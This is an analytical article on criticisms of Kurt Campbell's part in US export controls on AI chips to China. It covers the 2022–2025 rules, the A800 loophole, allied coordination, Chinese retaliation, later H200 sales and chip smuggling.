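# Criticisms of Kurt Campbell's approach to AI, chips and China

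## Campbell's part in Biden's AI and chip policy

Kurt Campbell, an American diplomat and Asia specialist, held two senior posts under President Joe Biden while the United States cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and opened talks with Beijing about AI's risks. He became coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that advises the president on foreign policy and coordinates the departments, when Biden took office on 20 January 2021. In February 2024 he became deputy secretary of state, the State Department's second-ranking official, and served until the administration ended in January 2025. Critics have attacked both the chip restrictions and the talks, but other officials had a larger role than Campbell in much of this policy.

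Campbell came to the job with a long record on Asia. *Kurt Campbell on Talking to China Again* (Davis, 2023) traces his path from the Pentagon under Bill Clinton to the Obama State Department, where he helped devise the "pivot" of American military and diplomatic attention to Asia. By 2018 he was arguing in *Foreign Affairs* that engagement had failed to remake China. He also co-founded a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and was founding chairman and chief executive of The Asia Group, a strategic advisory and capital management firm, according to the official biography in Hill Heat's *Nomination of Kurt Campbell to be Deputy Secretary of State* (2023). He is now the firm's chairman again. A consultancy of this kind has a commercial stake in how Washington regulates trade and technology in Asia, so Campbell is not a disinterested commentator on chip sales, though that is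 no reason to dismiss what he has said about them since leaving office.

### Chips and export controls

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images or other data. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers link thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and they need more of these chips to serve users after training. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, but no single country makes everything they require. The MIT Center for International Studies describes a supply chain that runs from design through fabrication to manufacturing equipment and passes through Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The United States can therefore slow China's AI industry by withholding an indispensable part, provided that no ally sells a substitute.

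The United States does this through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Kendler (2023), then a senior BIS official, told Congress that the bureau shared the work with offices in the Defense, Energy and State departments. The State Department, which Campbell later joined, took part through its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

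When the first Trump administration blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, it discovered a gap in ordinary export controls. Suppliers said that goods they shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for a 2025 history of the controls, reports that in 2020 the Commerce Department turned to an obscure provision called the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It let Washington block the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from selling chips to Huawei because TSMC used American technology to make them, even though they were made in Taiwan and did not pass through the United States. While Biden's officials were preparing to use the rule against China's AI industry, they used it against Russia after the invasion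 of Ukraine in February 2022.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the intention as a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would control few technologies but control those strictly. Former officials recall Biden urging them to "use a scalpel". Four people who knew of his instructions recall that he also gave a more aggressive one, "Go for the jugular", about economic and technological competition with China in general. In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as semiconductors was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". It is unclear how few technologies the government could control while pursuing that goal.

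The rules came in four main rounds. On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and would refuse licences by default. In October 2023 it banned the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first limits, and extended the restrictions to overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 it limited sales of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued the "AI diffusion" rule on chip sales worldwide, which the Trump administration rescinded that May.

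### Who made the chip policy

The Wire China credits the controls mainly to Sullivan and a group of former think-tank analysts who joined the administration in 2021. Several came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan. Chris McGuire had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and which recommended export controls on China in 2021. Even before Biden took office, members of this group had instructions to start work on chipmaking equipment, and they later extended the plan to AI chips. Former officials describe Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the NSC, as a key architect. He got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to support the controls. Biden had approved them by early 2022.

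The main figures at Commerce were the secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS. Raimondo pressed allied governments hard to match the American rules, but she did not always favor the strictest rules herself. One person told The Wire China that in the debate before the October 2023 update, her department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the other three agencies overruled it. State was evidently one of the three, though Campbell had not yet moved there.

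The article does not mention Campbell. This is only limited evidence that he had a minor role, since the reporters focused on the people who drafted the rules, and an official can influence a meeting without anyone mentioning it to a journalist three years later. But the article also covers the negotiations with Japan at length, and although Japan was part of Campbell's portfolio, the officials it names are Sullivan, Estevez and Raimondo. Campbell most likely supported the controls and advised on their regional side, but did not design them.

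Campbell's advice before October 2022 is not publicly known. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee later asked the White House whether the senior officials who discussed the rules that year had been unanimous, or whether Commerce, Defense or State had formally recommended against them. An answer would have given the departments' positions, not Campbell's, because he was then on the White House staff.

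### What Campbell did

Campbell's best-documented work was on alliances. Senator Ben Cardin, introducing him at a hearing in July 2024, credited him with a lead role in conceiving AUKUS, the pact under which the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Cardin also mentioned Campbell's work on the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and on cooperation between Washington, Tokyo and Seoul (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Strategic Competition with the PRC*, 2025). None of these is a chip agreement, and none includes the Netherlands, home of the chipmaking equipment company ASML, whose cooperation Washington most needed alongside Japan's.

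The clearest sign of Campbell's involvement in allied chip policy dates from January 2023, when the United States was trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own equipment makers. Biden had just raised the matter with the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida. In a Reuters report carried by the Malay Mail (2023), Campbell told a think-tank audience that Kishida was "studying it carefully" and that the consultations had been "very productive". By the end of the month, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to follow the American lead. Campbell clearly knew how the talks stood and spoke for the White House about them, but his remarks do not show that he conducted them. Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in Washington that month. In The Spokesman-Review's *Expect more China-related tech crackdowns, U.S. official says*, Estevez named himself, the national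 security adviser and the commerce secretary as the people telephoning allies. In 2024, when Campbell was at the State Department, the South China Morning Post reported that Estevez would press Japan and the Netherlands for further limits.

Campbell also took part in high-level diplomacy with Beijing. He accompanied Sullivan to Vienna in May 2023 to meet Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, and he told senators that he attended the summit between Biden and President Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, that November. That summit led to the Geneva talks on AI risk in May 2024. Chhabra and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side in Geneva, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Campbell was second in command at the State Department, which gives him some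 institutional responsibility for the talks, but it is unclear how closely he supervised them.

As deputy secretary, Campbell dealt with chips mostly when they affected relations with third countries. Asked in writing how the United States would stop China from obtaining American technology through G42, an Emirati AI company working with Microsoft, he answered that Washington had adapted its export controls to reduce the risk of diversion. At the July 2024 hearing, he said of Gulf states that wanted close technology ties with both the United States and China, "They are going to have to make some choices." That September, he promised the House that he would look into wider export control exemptions for Britain and Australia under AUKUS, which were unrelated to chip sales to China (Export Compliance Daily, *State Dept. Will Consider Expanding AUKUS Exemptions, Official Says*, 2024).

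In public Campbell defended the controls, but with less enthusiasm for denial as a strategy than Sullivan's speech might suggest. When Davis asked him in July 2023 whether the administration was hobbling China, he rejected the idea, pointing to record trade between the two countries the year before and saying the government had picked out "a few key technologies". About two months later, in *Kurt Campbell on Grand Strategy*, Schneider asked whether he worried more about controls being too tight or too loose. Campbell called it complicated, then said he would "probably be more worried about too loose". But he acknowledged "active debates" about how well such restrictions work, and said the most important step was "running faster", meaning investment at home. When asked how he would define success for the October 2022 controls, he gave no measure for judging later whether they had succeeded.

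He has kept to this position since. In February 2026, in The Star's *Former Biden official says US must work with allies to counter China*, he called Trump's sales of high-end chips to Beijing misguided. He conceded that the Biden administration had made mistakes on trade and rare earths, and that some sanctions on China had more to do with pleasing domestic interests than with strategy. The article does not report him naming the chip controls as a mistake.

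### The argument for allied scale

Campbell's essays link him more closely to the thinking behind the controls than his administrative role does. In "Competition Without Catastrophe", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, he and Sullivan argued that Washington should treat competition with China as a condition to manage and should seek coexistence on terms favourable to American interests. They wanted to restrict technology only where national security or human rights were at stake, and to leave ordinary trade alone. The same selectivity is recognisable in the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy, which Sullivan went on to develop.

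"Underestimating China", which Campbell wrote in 2025 with Rush Doshi, a former NSC colleague, is gloomier about American power. Its argument depends on the difference between size and scale, which is the ability to turn size into results. Explaining the essay to Schneider, Doshi compared the United States with Victorian Britain, which industrialised first and then lost its lead to larger countries that had learned the same methods. By his figures, China's share of world manufacturing rose from about 6% to nearly 32% in some twenty-five years, while the American share fell from about 30% to 15%. On this view, China's debts and ageing population are real weaknesses, but they may take effect too late to matter in the decades when the contest is decided.

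Campbell and Doshi conclude that the United States can match China only together with its allies. Combined, they have roughly three times China's economic output at market exchange rates, or twice after adjusting for local prices, and 1.5 to 2 times its share of manufacturing. Campbell and Doshi want the United States and its allies to build up each other's capacity. For example, Korean and Japanese firms would invest in American shipyards, and American submarine technology would go to Australia. Campbell also argues for a protected allied market in *Dr. Kurt Campbell Returns to Tea Leaves to Discuss The China Challenge* (2025), an episode of his own firm's podcast.

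The weak point in Campbell's argument is that the combined output of a dozen or more countries measures their power only if they act together. Doshi himself called the advantage theoretical until policy makes it real. Chip policy is an awkward test case because Dutch and Japanese officials were reluctant in 2022, and the administration issued the October controls without them. Estevez described going alone as "a down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear costs too. The allies followed within four months, though with narrower rules, so the gamble was not a clear failure. But the administration Campbell worked for made its most consequential technology decision before it assembled the coalition, while his argument implies that the coalition should come first.

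Some critics of the Biden administration's policy hold that the chip controls escalated the rivalry with China and spoiled the chances of cooperation on AI safety, while others hold that the controls leaked and came too late, and that the talks with Beijing were too limited to be worth much. Few of them single out Campbell. The House Republicans who asked about the 2022 deliberations blamed Commerce, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party sent its complaint about loopholes in the December 2024 rule to Raimondo. Senator James Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, did confront Campbell at his confirmation hearing in December 2023, but his complaint was about the administration's dialogues with China in general. According to the South China Morning Post's *Senator peppers US State Department nominee Kurt Campbell with questions about China*,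 Risch said that Beijing wanted to tie the United States up in working groups and "use them to constrain our policies".

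## The charge that the chip controls escalated the rivalry

The argument that the chip controls escalated the rivalry with China starts from a speech Jake Sullivan gave on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the October controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he called for "as large of a lead as possible" in place of the older "sliding scale" policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. The older policy let China keep improving, and let American companies keep selling it older products, as long as the gap stayed open. Sullivan also cited the restrictions on Russia as evidence that export controls could be both a preventive tool and "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

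The change had a technical reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed thirty-three former officials for a study of Biden's China policy, reports that the administration expected large clusters of older chips to soon match the computing power of the newest ones. A two-generation lead would then protect very little. But if the goal is the largest possible lead, no lead would satisfy Washington, and Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States would object to any Chinese progress in the field.

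The October controls hit civilian buyers as well as military ones, because the licence requirement covered Chinese customers in general. The same chip can train a model for a weapons laboratory or an online shop. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, judged that the rules aimed "to fatally undermine China's semiconductor fabrication capabilities". Biden's officials consistently justified them as a way to slow China's military modernisation. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, later told The Wire China that this was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real purpose was economic competition. Ball did not help write the 2022 rules, so his remark is an opinion about their purpose rather than an admission.

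Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, made the charge forcefully in *Foreign Policy* that October. Geopolitical Economy's *US waging 'unilateral' economic and tech war to halt China's rise*, a partisan article, quotes him at length. Bateman thought Washington had decided that "China's technological rise will be slowed at any price". In his account, "restrictionists" who wanted to separate the two countries' technology industries quickly had defeated colleagues who favoured incremental curbs. He expected the main damage to China to be economic and "well out of proportion" to the military and intelligence concerns that Washington cited. Bateman supported some restrictions, and had published his own plan for a partial separation that April. He objected to the scale of the new ones and to how little Washington had consulted allies beforehand.

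Jessica Chen Weiss, a Cornell political scientist who had just spent a year on the State Department's policy planning staff, is another early critic. Weiss (2022) warned in *The China Trap* of "a growing danger of catastrophic conflict" if Washington stayed on its course. She wrote in August, before the October controls, so her criticism applies to the general direction of policy. She also granted that Beijing's conduct had given Washington good reason for concern. A year later, the Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* made a similar argument about Biden's approach. It argued that both governments regard the targeted industries as vital to their future, and that trying to hold China in permanent subordination also threatens the legitimacy of its leaders, who therefore cannot simply absorb the loss. The institute called the result an "escalatory cycle of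 exclusion and retaliation".

### Diplomacy and retaliation after October 2022

The administration knew that the controls would damage relations with China, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, NSC officials judged that slowing China's technological progress was urgent enough to justify the damage. Relations were already poor, because China had staged large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island in August 2022. One official recalled that Beijing's reaction to the visit "enabled us to pull the trigger". Biden had approved the controls months earlier, so the crisis influenced their timing but not the decision to impose them. The crisis also makes it difficult to tell how much of the damage to relations came from the controls.

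The diplomatic record does not fit the most alarming version of the charge. Less than six weeks after the October controls, Biden and Xi met in Bali for more than three hours. They agreed that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would visit China, and they opened a channel between Sullivan and Beijing's top foreign policy official that lasted for the rest of Biden's term. A Chinese surveillance balloon over American territory, rather than a dispute about chips, interrupted this progress in February 2023. This evidence comes largely from Biden's own officials, who had reason to present the relationship as well managed, but the meetings did take place. Weiss warned of a danger that would grow over the long run, so a few years without a war do not refute the warning.

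China's restrictions on mineral exports are better evidence for the critics' charge. The Wire China describes the October controls as the trigger for a cycle of retaliation in which Beijing restricted American access to more and more critical minerals and rare earths. In July 2023 Beijing announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States one day after Washington tightened the chip rules again, which is hard to explain as a coincidence.

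China took larger steps in 2025, and their origin is more complicated. On 4 April it began to require licences for seven rare earth elements and related magnets. It expanded the system on 9 October and later suspended the expansion. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo attributes the system to the cumulative impact of American export controls and expects it to constrain American policy towards China for a decade. He points out that all US missile guidance systems contain rare earth magnets, and thinks Beijing will probably never license them for American military use. Triolo is a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China, so he too has a commercial interest in the subject.

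Triolo's explanation seems too simple for April, because China's licensing rule came two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Campbell also made the connection with tariffs, saying in February 2026 that when Washington threatens enormous tariffs, Beijing answers with an "almost scalpel-like approach" on rare earths or in some other area (The Star). The October expansion fits Triolo's account better, since it followed a new American rule extending export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies, but the Trump administration issued that rule. Triolo dates the preparation of China's licensing system to 2022. Most plausibly, Biden's controls gave Beijing a reason to build the system, and Trump's measures prompted its heaviest use.

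### The self-reliance argument

Critics often combine the charge of escalation with the complaint that the controls failed commercially, but the two are separate. Controls that crippled China's AI industry might provoke Beijing more than any other policy, and American companies could still lose a large market for no gain under controls that provoked nobody. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), for instance, bases its case entirely on the controls' failure, arguing that chips are no lasting chokepoint because enforcement has gaps and developers such as China's DeepSeek can get more out of limited hardware with better algorithms.

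Some Biden officials held a version of this view while the administration was still preparing the rules. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. They expected China to catch up either way, and thought dependence would give Washington leverage in later negotiations. They thought that if the United States cut off the best chips, Beijing would build its own industry and might end up about as capable and much less dependent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared some of this scepticism. In December 2024, after two years of enforcing the controls, she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

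Outside government, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has repeatedly made this charge. *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) predicted Chinese retaliation and faster self-sufficiency. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) concluded that Washington is "hastening" China's rise, because shutting out Nvidia gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought a better American product, and Nvidia loses revenue that it would have spent on research. ITIF's main example is Huawei. TSMC manufactured Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in Taiwan in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there. Analysts expected a later model to match Nvidia's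 H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, at 60 to 70% of the cost.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) extends the argument to other countries. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its data centre chips become nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers there will have a reason to buy the whole system from Huawei.

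China was pursuing self-reliance long before the October controls, which weakens this argument. Huawei moved its production because of the first Trump administration's restrictions, and had finished by 2022. Two of the three national chip funds ITIF lists also predate Biden's presidency. They were worth 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, followed by 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. ITIF also cites Chris Miller of Tufts University, who estimates that Chinese governments at all levels have invested the equivalent of America's 2022 chip subsidy law in virtually every year since 2014. The controls may have intensified the effort, and the 2024 fund is about two-thirds larger than the one before it, but three funds are too few to show how much of the increase the controls caused.

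Critics of the controls can also overstate what China's chipmakers have achieved. The RealClearMarkets column *China Has Withstood the Export Restrictions That Hold the US Back* (2026) calls the controls "futile" because SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has produced a 5-nanometre chip comparable to Samsung's. A single advanced design does not show that SMIC can make AI chips in the numbers China needs. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far short of its demand.

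The limits on chipmaking equipment probably explain part of that shortfall, and ITIF supports them. It credits Biden with bringing Japan and the Netherlands into those limits, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". This is the part of the policy closest to Campbell's argument for working through allies. ITIF mostly objects to the ban on selling finished chips.

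### The H20 and H200 sales

In 2025 Washington began to reverse that ban, which partly tested the self-reliance argument. If access to American chips keeps China dependent, Chinese companies should buy them when they can.

The first case was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below Biden's limits. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025, which cost Nvidia about $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and the company announced that the government had promised licences. In August the administration cleared sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In September Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. ITIF takes this as proof that the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted", a protected market for domestic chips. But the episode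 is also awkward for ITIF, because if Beijing is willing to block purchases itself, lifting an American ban will not keep China dependent. ITIF answers that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products, and that Washington should press for access to them in trade talks.

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Sullivan told *The New York Times* that the decision was "nuts". The terms followed in January 2026, and Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) sets them out:

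- The government considers each application individually, where BIS had previously refused by default.
- Exports to China may not exceed 50% of the volume sold to American customers.
- Sellers must check their customers to prevent military use.
- The US government collects 25% of the sale price.

Brookings defended relaxing the chip controls by arguing that AI progress had levelled off, so a short lead in computing power would no longer give a decisive advantage. AI capabilities advanced quickly during the rest of 2026, so supporters of selling chips to China now need a different argument.

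Very few Nvidia H200 chips reached China for months. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences but that deliveries were still negligible. The first H200s arrived in August, when Beijing loosened its own import block and ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, took deliveries (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by then.

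Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That is less than half of what the H20 restriction had cost it the year before. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

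### Campbell's reply

Campbell criticised these sales twice in 2026. In February he said, as quoted by The Star, that the "open door policy on technology in some circumstances has been misguided". The phrase "in some circumstances" leaves room for some sales.

He gave a fuller answer in May, shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing, on *Single Combat*, a podcast from his firm, The Asia Group. He said the Biden administration had believed that the United States held "a few areas of narrow advantage", and named certain kinds of lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and AI chips more advanced than China could make. Trump and his advisers, he said, had rejected the policy of restricting them. Campbell attributed to one adviser, David Sacks, the idea that sales would "addict China to our tech stack" and stop it from diversifying. He called this "a profound misreading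 of where President Xi wants to take China". Campbell said that every strategic text of Xi's he had seen put technological mastery and less reliance on foreign chips first, so China would not become addicted. He also said that most of the restrictions had been bipartisan.

Biden's team had made much the same argument when chipmakers were lobbying against the controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the officials argued that Xi's drive to replace American technology already undermined the case for keeping China dependent on it, and that sales would only help China's military and hackers develop AI faster.

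Beijing's coolness towards the H20 fits Campbell's view well, and so does its decision to let two large companies have some H200s while domestic suppliers kept most of the market. But the same behaviour fits the critics' view. Washington banned the A800 and H800 a year after Nvidia designed them to comply with American rules. It later restricted the H20, promised licences for it and then demanded a share of the revenue, all within five months. Any Chinese government would learn from this not to rely on American supply, whatever Xi had wanted before. In 2022 Chinese customers still provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue, so Beijing was then tolerating a good deal of dependence, though perhaps only because domestic chips were too poor to replace Nvidia's.

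The two sides are partly answering different questions. China's chip funds support Campbell's account of where the country's goal of independence came from, while the critics have a reasonable case that the controls made that goal more urgent. But Campbell's prediction does not depend on what caused Beijing's distrust. Even if American policy created that distrust, more chip sales are unlikely to remove it now, and the events of 2025 and 2026 mostly support his prediction.

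Even if China will become independent anyway, that alone is no reason for the United States to withhold the chips, since Nvidia could still earn money in the meantime and take some business from Huawei. Campbell's argument needs another premise, which Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the NSC under both Trump and Biden, supplied in The Wire China. She argued that China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, so American sales give it "a bridge between their short term constraints and the long term goal". Beijing's selective approach to the H200 gives her argument some support, because a government that controls imports can let in foreign chips where it is short of them and still reserve most orders for domestic firms.

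Campbell's reply is weaker against the charge of provocation. "Narrow" describes how many technologies are controlled, but Bateman objected to the breadth of the economic damage from withholding them. The controls also expanded later, which undercuts the description. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) supports a small yard in principle but observes that under Biden "the yard kept getting bigger". Bipartisan support shows that Washington agreed on the policy, but it could not reassure Beijing that the aim was limited, and may well have suggested that the restrictions would outlast any one president.

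Campbell concedes that the Biden administration made mistakes, but he probably does not count the chip controls among them. On trade, where he "would not give us particularly high marks", he regretted that the administration had not offered Asian countries more open ties. The Star does not identify the sanctions that he thought had served domestic interests, but he probably did not mean the chip restrictions, since export controls are distinct from sanctions and he defended the restrictions three months later. His admission that the administration did too little about rare earths is more relevant to the charge of escalation. Officials who expected the chip controls to damage relations had good reason to expect China to use the materials it dominates, and by Campbell's own account they did not prepare enough.

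## The charge that the controls leaked and came too late

Critics who wanted stricter controls mostly shared the administration's aims. They complained that BIS drew the limits too narrowly, took a year or more to correct them and could not enforce them. Those in Congress blamed the Commerce Department far more than Campbell, who himself tended to worry more about loose controls than tight ones.

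### How the A800 got past the 2022 rule

The October 2022 controls defined an advanced AI chip by two measurements, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set the threshold for computing power at 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold for exchanging data with other chips was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The data rate matters because developers split the training of a large model among many chips, which must keep exchanging results and have to wait when the connection is slow.

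According to Nvidia's data sheet, its A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and exchanges data at 600 GB/s. Its computing score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the limit, and its data rate is exactly at the limit. Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a guide for server buyers, describes this data rate as the "only difference" between the A100 and the A800.

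| Chip | Computing score | Data rate | Licence needed in October 2022? | Licence needed in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |

For Chinese buyers, the connection that links chips inside a server was a third slower. This didn't affect anyone running a model small enough to fit on a single chip.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-rate threshold, so a computing score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of computing power relative to chip area, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by using many smaller chips. Lenovo had withdrawn the A800 by 26 October.

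Thea Kendler, the BIS official who testified in 2023, defended such revisions, saying the line had to move as information changed. That is a reasonable defence of updating the rules, but a weak defence of the delay over the A800. Nvidia announced the chip in November 2022, so BIS had known about the gap for eleven months before closing it. Disagreement inside the government may explain some of the delay, since Commerce had proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip much like the A800.

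### Memory and chipmaking equipment

BIS took even longer to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it running. It imposed limits in December 2024, twenty-six months after the first chip controls. Until then, Chinese companies designing their own AI chips could buy the memory from foreign suppliers.

ThePrint's *US lawmakers criticise loopholes in new export control rules* (2024) reported that the leaders of the House China committee, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, welcomed the memory limits in a letter to Raimondo that week but objected to other parts of the rule. Bloomberg's *GOP China Panel Chair Slams US Chip Curbs for Huawei Loopholes* (2024) describes their main example, a provision that restricted some of SMIC's factories more tightly than others. A company that owns both kinds of factory may be able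 to buy equipment for the less restricted one and use it to help the other. The two lawmakers also complained that BIS had left CXMT, a Chinese memory manufacturer, off its blacklist.

The gap in controls on chipmaking equipment bears most directly on Campbell's approach. In October 2022, Washington stopped American companies from supplying China's advanced chip factories. Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling until their governments acted, and then under looser rules. Estevez called moving first "a down payment" to allies, and waiting would also have let American machines go to China throughout the negotiations. But when the administration extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which avoided a confrontation with them but left the differences in place. Campbell's strategy depends on allies acting willingly, so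 such gaps are partly a consequence of it.

The problem outlasted Biden's term. At a House hearing in November 2025, witnesses still listed insufficient allied controls among the main weaknesses, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). One witness, Chris McGuire, had helped develop the chip policy as a Biden official. His *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) called equipment controls the "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology competition. In December 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would ban sales to China of all immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. These are the most advanced chipmaking machines that China can still buy.

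### Licences for Huawei and SMIC

Republicans had also been attacking BIS over Huawei and SMIC. Both companies were on the Commerce Department's blacklist, but suppliers could still apply for licences to sell to them. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opened its hearing *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023) by saying that in six months BIS had approved licences worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC.

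Those figures are the value of what suppliers were licensed to sell. Suppliers don't have to ship everything a licence allows, so actual sales may have been much lower. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, objected that the totals gave no information about the goods, and that approvals outnumber refusals because companies rarely apply when they expect to be turned down. He also noted that State, Defense and Energy review the applications alongside BIS. Reuters had reported similar totals in 2021 for licences issued between November 2020 and April 2021, so Trump's officials issued some of them, and all predate the October 2022 controls. The totals show that blacklisted companies could still buy a great deal, but they are not evidence that AI chips reached China.

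SMIC gave McCaul a better example in 2023, when it made an advanced 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone. That autumn he and Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House China committee, wrote to Sullivan. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures*, they blamed "the bureaucracy that writes policies, adjudicates licenses, and identifies technology". They traced SMIC's rise to three BIS decisions:

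- In 2007 it gave SMIC the status of a trusted customer.
- In 2015 it lifted controls on some chipmaking tools.
- In 2020 it put SMIC on the blacklist but adopted a licensing policy full of loopholes.

All three decisions predate Biden's presidency, so they say more about BIS as an institution than about Biden's officials.

Estevez told McCaul's committee in March 2024 that SMIC had "potentially" broken American law by making the 7-nanometre chips, and would not say whether BIS was investigating. Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024) reports that SMIC had acquired the American equipment before BIS tightened its rules on chipmaking tools in 2023. This supports the charge that the controls came too late, because a ban on new sales does not remove machines already in the factory.

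### The accusation of delay for diplomacy

McCaul and Gallagher also complained that in August 2023 BIS had taken 27 companies off a list of buyers it had been unable to verify. The companies had been on the list for an average of 728 days, although BIS's own rule called for blacklisting after 60 days without a check. The removals came days before Raimondo visited Beijing. They were not necessarily a concession, although the timing looks bad, because a company can leave the list once BIS has managed to check it.

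Reuters reported in May 2023 that the State Department had held back measures against China after the balloon incident, including export controls affecting Huawei, to limit the damage to relations. The department denied this. Campbell was still at the White House then. BIS issued the October 2023 chip rule about four weeks before Biden met Xi in Woodside, which is evidence against a general freeze, but officials might still have been able to issue it months earlier.

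### Smuggling and enforcement

Smuggling seems to have become large only after BIS closed the A800 gap. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023. His industry sources said large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. Chinese companies had little reason to pay smugglers while they could buy an A800 legally. Allen also said smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and attaching them to other machines.

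Nobody knows how many chips were smuggled into China. The best-known early estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank Campbell co-founded. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes, taking order sizes and other inputs from press reports where it could. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, order chips in bulk and re-export some of them. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

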